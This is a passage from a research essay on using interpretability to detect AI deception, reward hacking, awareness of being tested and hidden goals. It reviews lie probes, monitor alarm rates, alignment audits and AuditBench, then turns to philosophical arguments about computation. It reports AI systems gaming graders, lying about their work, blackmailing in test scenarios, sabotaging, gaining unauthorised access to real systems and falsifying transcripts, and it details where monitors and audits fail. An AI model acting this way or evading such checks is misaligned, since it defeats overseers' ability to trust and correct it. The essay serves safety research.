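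The researchers had more success with a direction that tracks whether the model knows the answer, instead of whether it is being dishonest. To find it, they gave the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, wrote the same denial after each, and compared the activations. This direction separated false denials from honest ones on Llama (0.793) and Mistral (0.840), and narrowly on Qwen. It failed to do so on Gemma, but only 34 lies were available there. Such a detector could catch a model that feigns ignorance even if the model has no general representation of lying. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

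The AUROC also measures only how well a probe ranks answers, whereas a monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. One ordinary probe ranked the false denials well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but it caught none of the 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to everyday instructions. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset, so that it flagged 1% of that dataset's honest answers, helped somewhat, but none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

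An ordinary probe did well on 1,730 further lies that Llama told under unfamiliar system prompts, scoring 0.971. The detector based on characters did worse than ordinary probes on Qwen, even after the researchers got that model to play the characters properly, and they could not explain why.

Monitors that read text remain strong competitors. Al Zami and colleagues report that on Liars' Bench, a language model reading the transcript was the best detector overall, although it could not catch the false denials. Internal evidence is most useful for lies like these, which nothing in the text reveals. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for building a separate probe for each kind of deception, using pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds, from white lies to forgery. This approach is sensible for kinds of deception that someone can name in advance.

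### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means earning the reward for a task without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by manipulating the program that grades the work. It is easier to study than lying because models do it often. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported it in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks. Goodfire defined reward hacking broadly. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution instead of working one out, so these rates should not be read as rates of serious harm.

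Goodfire's researchers computed a direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what it represented, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use, and another described a program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage is a coding task, which suggests the direction has to do with gaming a measure in general. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning.

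The company says that the signal "accompanies" reward hacking and proposes pausing runs to stop hacks in progress, so its claim is about detecting hacks as they happen. An agent may work on a task for hours, so an alarm partway through can still prevent most of the damage, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the cheating before the agent started.

#### When the signal appears

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked at timing directly in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They trained versions of three small models on different proportions of reward-hacking examples. They built their monitor from the versions trained on no such examples and those trained only on them, then tested it on the versions trained on mixtures. Its verdicts on these agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The F1 score, which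 falls with both missed hacks and false alarms, was between 0.76 and 0.95.

The timing of the signal differed between models. In Llama it was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded. In Qwen it grew towards the end. In Falcon it came late when few training examples involved hacking, and was spread more evenly when many did. A monitor tuned to the first few hundred words would therefore work better on some models than on others.

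The monitor in this experiment learned to tell the activations of a model trained to hack from those of a model trained normally, and every word a model wrote was labelled according to that model's training. An early signal may therefore be a general trace of the training to hack, present whether or not the model intended to cheat. Showing that the signal precedes a particular hack would require a single model that cheats only some of the time, and a record of the step at which each act of cheating begins.

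Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, summarises a model's activations as movement between a small number of overall states. In a coding model that cheated, the method showed the model moving from problem solving to reasoning about an exploit, and then to carrying it out. An alarm during the middle stage would come before the act, though after the model had begun to consider it. Qu prepared the monitor on an earlier version of the model, without examples of hacking that the model had produced. Unlike the lie detectors that lost accuracy after chat training, the monitor still worked after further training had made hacking more common, although this result concerns one kind of misbehaviour in successive versions of one model.

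Monitors without access to an agent's activations can also give some early warning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a probe that reads a separate network's summary of the agent's actions. When the researchers deleted one action at a time and measured how the score changed, they found that about 54% of the signal came from the first fifth of a run. The agents tended to inspect how their work would be checked before they cheated. To improve on this probe, an internal monitor would have to flag the agent before the inspection, or distinguish an agent that inspects the checks innocently from one that intends to cheat.

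### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million transcripts, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

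$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

More than 99 alarms in 100 are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless transcript in 10,500 while catching 95% of the bad ones. The best lie detectors in Al Zami and colleagues' strict test caught 47% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, about one alarm in 214 would be real.

Real rates of misbehaviour can be lower than one in 10,000. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, roughly one in 250 of the imaginary monitor's alarms would have been correct. The rate can also be far higher. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people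 and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). About 96% of the same monitor's alarms would have been correct in those tests. At the rates of reward hacking that Goodfire measured, the figure would be about 99% or more. The value of an alarm therefore depends as much on how common misbehaviour is where the monitor is running as on how accurate the monitor is.

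A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another detector, just as accurate, examines only the 10,094 transcripts that the first one flagged. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second flags about 90 of the 95 bad transcripts and only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two checks together miss about 10 in every 100 bad transcripts, compared with 5 for the first detector alone.

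The gain depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both react to fictional crimes, for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. If it confirmed half of them, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. A probe combined with a model that reads the transcript is therefore likely to be more useful than two probes trained on similar examples. The probe needs little enough compute to run on everything, and the slower model has to read only about 1% of the transcripts.

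Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search that did not use activations. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 1% of the transcripts it reviewed, it would have produced 92,000 false alarms, so a search on this scale needs either a very accurate second stage or a third stage.

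### Models that silently suspect a test

Developers rely heavily on tests before release, and these are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that recognised tests and behaved better in them could pass them all and still misbehave everywhere else. Evaluators can discount a result when the model writes that it suspects a test, but they don't know which results to discount if it suspects one without writing so.

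In steering experiments in 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, to look for the same suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, the model declined to do so and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's text for its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

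To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random positions from the model's replies in each transcript. Another model graded the NLA's text for each position, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 texts showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of cases in an evaluation of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never voiced suspicion there. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming problems, and under 1% on real Claude.ai conversations that users had allowed the company to train on. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, but both were conversations about designing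 evaluations. Anthropic treated this 4% as a rough noise level. The figure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations the company examined, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

#### Checking a reading without a right answer

Nobody can directly check what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should strengthen or weaken the belief and observed whether the readings changed accordingly.

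The comparison between tests and real use was one such check. For another, they steered the model with a direction found by comparing its activations on a prompt that announced a test and a similar prompt that did not. Steering towards this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

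These checks make it unlikely that the readings are invented, but they leave some doubt about what the readings measure. Steering adds information about testing to the activations, so an NLA that reads activations at all should report more of it, whether or not the model's beliefs have changed. Rewriting a prompt changes its style as well as its plausibility. On SWE-bench, some of the texts graded as aware described the input only as consistent with the benchmark's format. A model could recognise the format of a famous benchmark without behaving differently.

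The percentages are also not probabilities of belief. The threshold of one text in 50 was arbitrary, and sampling a different number of positions would have given different rates. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 random positions usually missed the short passage where the model expressed it. Even the positions next to such a passage showed no awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare one test or condition with another.

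Asking the model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test would be simpler, but a model that rereads the whole transcript may work out something it had not noticed at the time, and a deceptive one may not answer truthfully. The researchers consider the NLA less prone to both problems because it receives one activation at a time and its training rewards a full account of that activation. They describe the first of these advantages as speculation.

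This uncertainty already affects how people interpret safety results. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both tested a range of models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Better training would suggest that the newer models will also behave better in real use, but if they had merely recognised the test, their good behaviour would not be evidence of improvement.

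Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic's search found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. A model that believed those instructions would have had little reason to hold back. A monitor that treated awareness of a test as reassuring would have been wrong in these incidents.

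### Investigations after the fact

Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. Its first search, in July, missed a set of transcripts in which the model had also had internet access. The company found these transcripts, which included the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. They dated from January, so the unauthorised access had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An activation monitor could have detected the access sooner only if it had been running on those evaluations and had responded to that kind of act.

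A lie detector might not have responded to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' part in them to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that has convinced itself an action is allowed may not represent it as dishonest. A lie detector might also miss many of the milder cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), because they may involve no lie. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

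Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It therefore knew what its models were inclined to do, but could not predict from this when or where they would do it.

AISI opened its own investigation into Mythos 5. AISI (2026) set out to examine "if, when, why, and how" models take unintended actions, and internal evidence can help most with the question of why. A transcript records what a model did and what it wrote about its actions, but it may not show whether the model believed its targets were real or knew it was exceeding its instructions.

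Anthropic has used internal evidence to answer similar questions about smaller misdeeds in its audits of models before release. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are short pieces of code that stand for longer ones, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its answer stating that it had not. The answer did not reveal why the model made this false statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's texts referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. This suggests deliberate deceit rather than carelessness, but it rests on a kind of claim about the model's reasoning that nobody can check against the input.

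In another case, the internal evidence made the model's behaviour look less deceptive. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and did not mention the discrepancy, which looks like a lie about what the tool had returned. The NLA's texts mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer. They also suggested that the model had worked out 491 itself before it used the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive. They checked part of this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that the model drew on both numbers when it answered, but more strongly on the one it had calculated.

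## Finding a hidden goal before it is acted on

An alignment audit is a systematic search for unwanted goals or tendencies in a model. Unlike an incident investigation, it usually has to begin without a transcript in which something went wrong. The auditor has the model, perhaps some of its training data, and limited time. What to look for depends on what a goal inside a language model would be.

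### What would count as a goal

In the fullest sense, a goal is an outcome that the model represents and that guides its choices. The maze agent's cheese channels are a small example, because researchers redirected the agent by altering them. A language model with such a goal should find new means when the old ones stop working, and adopt a new behaviour when it learns that the behaviour serves the outcome. If researchers alter the representation, the model's choices should change to match.

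A model could also have a stable disposition without representing any outcome that the disposition serves. For example, a model rewarded in training for putting chocolate in recipes might keep doing so without representing a purpose for the chocolate. It would then keep adding chocolate even after learning that its graders now prefer cinnamon, and an auditor who searched its activations for a purpose would find none.

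The tendency to deceive might instead belong to a character the model plays. Language models learn from text by many people and can write in many voices, including that of the helpful assistant. If deceit is a trait of the assistant character, it should weaken when the model writes as someone else. An auditor could then question another character about the assistant.

These possibilities can overlap, since a character may have goals of its own. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) leaves open which of them applies. Under its definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. Auditors can test this by observing the model's behaviour. But a model can meet the definition without representing the objective internally, in which case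 interpretability tools would have no representation of it to find.

A model may also represent something alarming that plays no part in its choices. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model the colour of grass. Two active features seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered only when the question was about the code that computers use for green.

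The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank them by how likely each was to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activate each feature. The score improved to 0.355 when Claude also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into.

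The same difficulty arose in the blackmail scenario, where several features seemed to concern desperation. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail the engineer instead of refusing. Strengthening the others did not, apparently because they related to discussing desperation rather than acting on it. An auditor who relied only on the features' labels could have reported desperation as a motive when it was only a topic the model was representing.

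### Goals and accidents

Some failures may have no goal of any kind behind them. Anthropic's study *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), published in January, offers a way to measure how consistent a model's failures are. It splits the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 13 every time, and another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Both are always off by 3, so their average squared error is 9. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's answers average 10, so its error is all variance and its incoherence is 1. In the study's terms, failures of the first kind look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and those of the second kind look like industrial accidents.

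The name comes from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 theory that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In a synthetic environment, the researchers found that variance increasingly dominated the error as models grew. If the same holds for real failures, auditors who look only for goals will miss most of them.

Error-incoherence can't establish whether a model has a goal, though. A model with a false belief about chemistry will make the same mistake every time, even if it has no goal. A model that sabotages only one company's code would seem erratic if an auditor averaged its errors over all users without grouping them by employer. A model with a fixed goal may also vary its methods, so only the end result is consistent. An auditor can use the measure to check whether there is a regularity to explain, provided they have chosen the right thing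 to measure.

### A model trained to please its graders

To test whether auditors can uncover a model's hidden goal, researchers need a model whose goal they already know. Marks and colleagues made one from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers commonly train chat assistants with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and giving lower ratings to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

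Researchers trained Haiku on made-up articles, memos and abstracts that described a set of errors. Some of these documents cited an imaginary Oxford study. The researchers then rewarded Haiku for exploiting 47 of the errors and trained it to hide what it was doing.

This second stage could have produced 47 separate habits, but the model also began to exploit the five errors that the researchers had left out of it. When they put a news article about a new error into the prompt, the model tended to exploit that one too, and did so more than it catered to the supposed preferences of mathematicians or academic reviewers. Versions not trained on the made-up documents showed much less of this behaviour. The researchers argue in Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that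 reward models supposedly like them. A fixed set of habits would not have adapted to the news article, so the model's response to it is good evidence of something closer to a goal.

The model's secrecy also depended partly on which character it was playing. The researchers had the model write both sides of 900 conversations. The simulated user gave away information about the errors in 11 of them, or 1.2%, compared with 0.2% for the assistant. When the model continued plain text about "the assistant", outside any conversation, it revealed important information in 57 of 500 attempts. The model was therefore secretive mainly when playing the assistant, though it could draw on the same knowledge when playing other characters. These tests do not show whether the goal was also tied to the assistant character.

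#### Four teams of auditors

Four teams then examined the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the model's odd behaviour to its knowledge of reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
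| 2 | Model weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled replies | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled replies and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The made-up documents accounted for about 450 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main body of training data, or 0.01%. Finding them was the breakthrough for each successful team, because the team could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or asking the model.

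One researcher on the first team entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the most active SAE features. After going through almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. The passages that activated it most strongly included the made-up documents.

The third team had the model's weights but did not examine its internals. It wrote the beginning of the model's reply, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by luck, through an invented person's name that kept recurring.

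The fourth team noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the model's unwanted behaviours. Without the training data, it could not rule out that someone had simply trained the model to show each of these behaviours.

#### What the sparse autoencoder added

The first team's speed may be weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appeared. Marks and colleagues later gave the same sentence to an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and one of the made-up documents came 20th. The tool had no access to the audited model, so it could not have been detecting anything hidden inside the model. The SAE feature might likewise have responded only to the topic of AI systems behaving badly.

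The SAE did better in other tests. Searching the training data with a recipe that contains out-of-place chocolate returns more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote such a recipe included some for reward-model errors. The researchers also recorded which features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary conversations. Of a million features, 83 were active there more than 90% of the time, and two of these concerned reward-model errors. The model's knowledge of these errors seems to have been active even in unrelated conversations.

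It is less clear how the features influenced the model's choices. Anthropic's summary describes them as causally responsible for the chocolate, because switching them on and off made a difference. But the full paper reports that while the size of the effect usually made sense, its direction often did not. For some errors, strengthening the feature made the corresponding behaviour less likely, which the researchers could not explain. The features were evidently involved in the behaviour, but if they represented a goal, strengthening them should have pushed the model towards it.

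Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help audits in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether it does in practice.

### AuditBench

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions of each behaviour by training models on either transcripts that displayed it or documents that described it, and then using one of two methods to train them not to confess.

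The auditor was an AI agent. In every attempt it could chat with the model and use one of 13 sets of tools, and it made 16 attempts on each model with each set. At the end of an attempt it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best tools raised this to over 50%, and neither used the model's activations. In both, an auxiliary model wrote varied prompts that led the audited model either to write the user's side of a conversation or to continue plain text. One audited model, for example, gave glowing feedback only to researchers from Anthropic. When prompted to write user messages, it wrote some that began by introducing the user as an Anthropic researcher. The agent sent these messages back to the model and saw the flattery.

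Tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results and helped mainly with easier targets. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, did best. In one group of models, they did better than chat on eight of the 14 behaviours and raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs also exposed that behaviour, because features for AI governance and regulation were among the most active across 50 unrelated prompts. In most other cases, SAEs added little.

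Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without the agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed often failed to make the agent more successful. The agent tended to use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting. It followed false leads, especially from models steered towards honesty, which sometimes gave false signs of misbehaviour. It also saw the hidden behaviour and dismissed it as an ordinary quirk. Better readings of activations would therefore not be enough, because an auditor also has to decide which to pursue and which to believe.

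The success rates overstate how much the agent would help a developer, who would still have much of the work to do after receiving ten suspicions, at most one of them correct. The rates also do not show how often the agent would wrongly suspect a harmless model, because every model in the benchmark concealed something.

### Auditing without the training data

The teams that succeeded in 2025 did so by finding documents that revealed the hidden goal. A real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents, so an auditor would want to find it in the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), on the same model that had learned to please its graders.

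In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditing agents succeeded with an SAE trained partly on the made-up documents and failed with one trained without them. To avoid this advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and their SAE only on generic text. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the model's training data found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3% with only other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's texts at many positions, and found one that described this as a known bias of reward models.

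This is the best evidence so far that an auditor can read a planted motive from activations. The agents still failed more than five times out of six, and some aspects of the experiment made success easier. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual quirks but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have no such earlier finding to help choose the layer.

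The verbaliser, the half of the NLA that writes the text, started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the made-up documents. Its text may have come partly from that training and not only from the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the goal, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the activations contained the goal.

NLAs helped agents find the motive that connected the odd behaviours, but did not help them find significantly more of the behaviours themselves. They were also not always the best way to find the motive. Agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the made-up documents found those documents almost at once. Agents with the complete training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and searched there.

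### A saboteur that did not hide

Developers also need to know whether the audits they actually run before a release would work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's own procedure on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of these to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but not to evade an audit.

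An automated agent put each model through about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to study the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The evidence came from what the models did and wrote, not from their activations.

The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two, but its summaries and average scores obscured them because all five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved erratically. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre. Incoherent failures of the kind *The Hot Mess of AI* describes can therefore hide a coherent goal, at least from an auditor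 who relies on averages.

In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur model to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused. Its action was good, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and the possibility that, if this was a test, refusing would earn it more freedom later. If the saboteur had not written this down, only evidence from its activations could have distinguished its refusal from an honest one.

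Treutlein and colleagues list harder cases they did not test. A saboteur might hide its intentions, do slightly worse work that looks like honest error, or behave well whenever it recognises an audit.

### Planted goals and unplanned ones

All these success rates concern goals that researchers planted, and an unplanned goal might be easier or harder to find.

Planting a goal makes the auditor's job easier in some ways. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their training documents stated the model's objective outright, which probably made the model more likely to talk about it and the related SAE features easier to find. A goal that grew out of many weak influences might not be stated anywhere in the training data, so a keyword search would not find it. Planting can also leave other traces. After the sabotage audit, researchers gave one of the sabotaging models the words "The next time I'm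 deployed," and it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. They suspect that this openness was a side effect of how they had trained it.

Deliberately planting a goal in a model can also make the goal harder to find. Marks and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep secrets, but a model that acquired a bad tendency by accident might not conceal it.

In AuditBench, models that had learned a behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that had learned the same behaviour from transcripts. Before they were trained not to confess, the models trained on documents admitted the behaviour in answer to about 51% of test questions, and the models trained on transcripts did so for about 9%. Since two artificial methods differ this much, nobody can assume that a model with an unplanned goal would fall between them in how easy it is to audit.

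Researchers plant goals in models because they cannot score an audit without knowing the right answer. They have had some success with behaviour that nobody planted. For example, NLAs helped trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples. But those replies were already visible, so the audit only had to explain them.

The unplanned misbehaviour that developers have reported also looks different from the planted kind. Anthropic blamed its 2026 security incidents on motivated reasoning, which looks more like a tendency that certain situations bring out than a secret goal that connects dozens of behaviours. Auditors who practise on secret goals may be preparing for the wrong problem. But developers would not have reported a well-hidden goal, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that such goals are rare.

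### Finding a problem and ruling one out

An audit that finds a hidden goal has done its job, even if the same method would have failed nine times out of ten. What to conclude from an audit that finds nothing depends on how often the method fails. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and $s$ the probability that the audit finds such a goal if there is one. If the audit never accuses a harmless model, the probability that a goal remains after a clean result is

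$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a model has a hidden goal is 10% before an audit, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit finds such goals 13% of the time when they exist, as the NLA agents did, the probability falls only to 8.8%. If it succeeds half the time, like the best tools in AuditBench, the probability falls to about 5.3%. The audit would have to succeed 95% of the time to lower the probability to about 0.6%.

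Repeating a weak audit helps if the failures are independent. If each attempt has a 13% chance of finding the goal, 22 attempts would find it with a probability of about 95%. But all 22 could fail for the same reason, such as the auditors reading the wrong layer. These values of $s$ also come from planted goals, so nobody knows the right value for an unplanned goal.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is still worth having as one safeguard among several. Audits since then fit his view well. Interpretability tools have found planted goals that other methods missed, but no tool has found them nearly often enough for a clean result to be reassuring.

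In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post on its change of direction, DeepMind urges researchers to choose problems where their skills give them an advantage. It also concedes that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the team's idea of useful work includes changing a model's internals without trying to explain them, such as steering a model so that it does not think it is being tested. Such steering could strengthen a clean audit result by making it less likely that the model behaved well only because it thought it was being tested.

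Anthropic's team changed its priorities partly to investigate recent incidents and partly because it saw a growing need for its tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As written reasoning becomes less informative, auditors need activations more.

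The move away from complete understanding makes it harder to show that a model is safe, because a full account of its mechanisms was the most direct way to show that the model had no harmful goal. The work both teams now favour is better suited to finding problems than to ruling them out.

Defenders of interpretability can answer that the alternatives are no better at ruling problems out. Behavioural tests also miss problems, and a capable model may tamper with the evidence. Henry, a blogger, describes how AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR, one of the groups involved, found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications.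 As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's activations.

Henry's example shows that transcripts alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that activations would have been more reliable. If developers train a model until a monitor of its internals stops flagging it, the model may be no safer.

A more ambitious reply is that today's tools are weak because nobody has trained one on a large enough scale. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model. Given a question, such as whether that model has an objective it would not admit to, the system would turn it into a test and produce data to support its answer. The plan relies on training with many tasks whose answers researchers can verify. Finding a hidden goal that arose by accident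 is not such a task, so the system would face the same difficulty as activation oracles.

For now, auditors can defend narrower claims about what a model is not doing. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that their audit would probably reveal a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They had built models that behaved this way and shown that the audit could tell them from harmless ones. To extend the claim to models that hide their sabotage, they would have to build such models and show that the audit catches them too.

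## Whether an interpretation describes the model or the interpreter

Auditors describe what they find inside a model in everyday words, such as "reward-model errors" or "desperation". These labels can be wrong, as "seeks yellow" was for the maze agents that preferred a green line to a yellow gem. Some philosophers go further and argue that a physical system computes something only under a description that somebody has chosen. If they are right, there may be nothing inside the model that could make a label right or wrong. Computer scientists have since proved and tested versions of this claim for neural networks.

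### A wall that runs a word processor

The best-known form of the argument comes from the philosopher John Searle's 1990 address, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Searle argued that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing is a computer only given someone's choice of how to describe it. A heart, by contrast, pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. On the textbook definition, computers manipulate 0s and 1s, but anyone who opens one finds only voltages. Other machines could do the same job with cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons. In each case, engineers decide which physical states to treat as 0 and which as 1.

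If computing requires only that someone can match physical states to the steps of a program, almost anything computes, which seems absurd. Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. Hilary Putnam had made a similar argument in 1988. A rock passes through countless physical states as it warms in the sun. If we label its state at noon "A", its state a minute later "B" and its state a minute after that "A" again, then by this standard the rock has run a program that goes from A to B and back to A.

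The trick works because the labels are assigned after the event and cover only what happened. A real program also determines what would have happened with a different input, which the rock's labels do not specify. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes David Chalmers's 1996 reply that a system runs a program only if its parts correspond to the program's parts and affect one another as the program requires. Labelling a rock's successive states does not meet this condition. Researchers can test it directly in a neural network by changing one activation and checking whether the rest of the computation changes as the supposed program requires.

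Searle thought a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he didn't think this answered his main point. He argued that even in a machine that passes every causal test, somebody has to choose which physical states count as which symbols.

### One circuit, two descriptions

Take a circuit with two input wires and one output wire, whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The table shows what it computes under two conventions.

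| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
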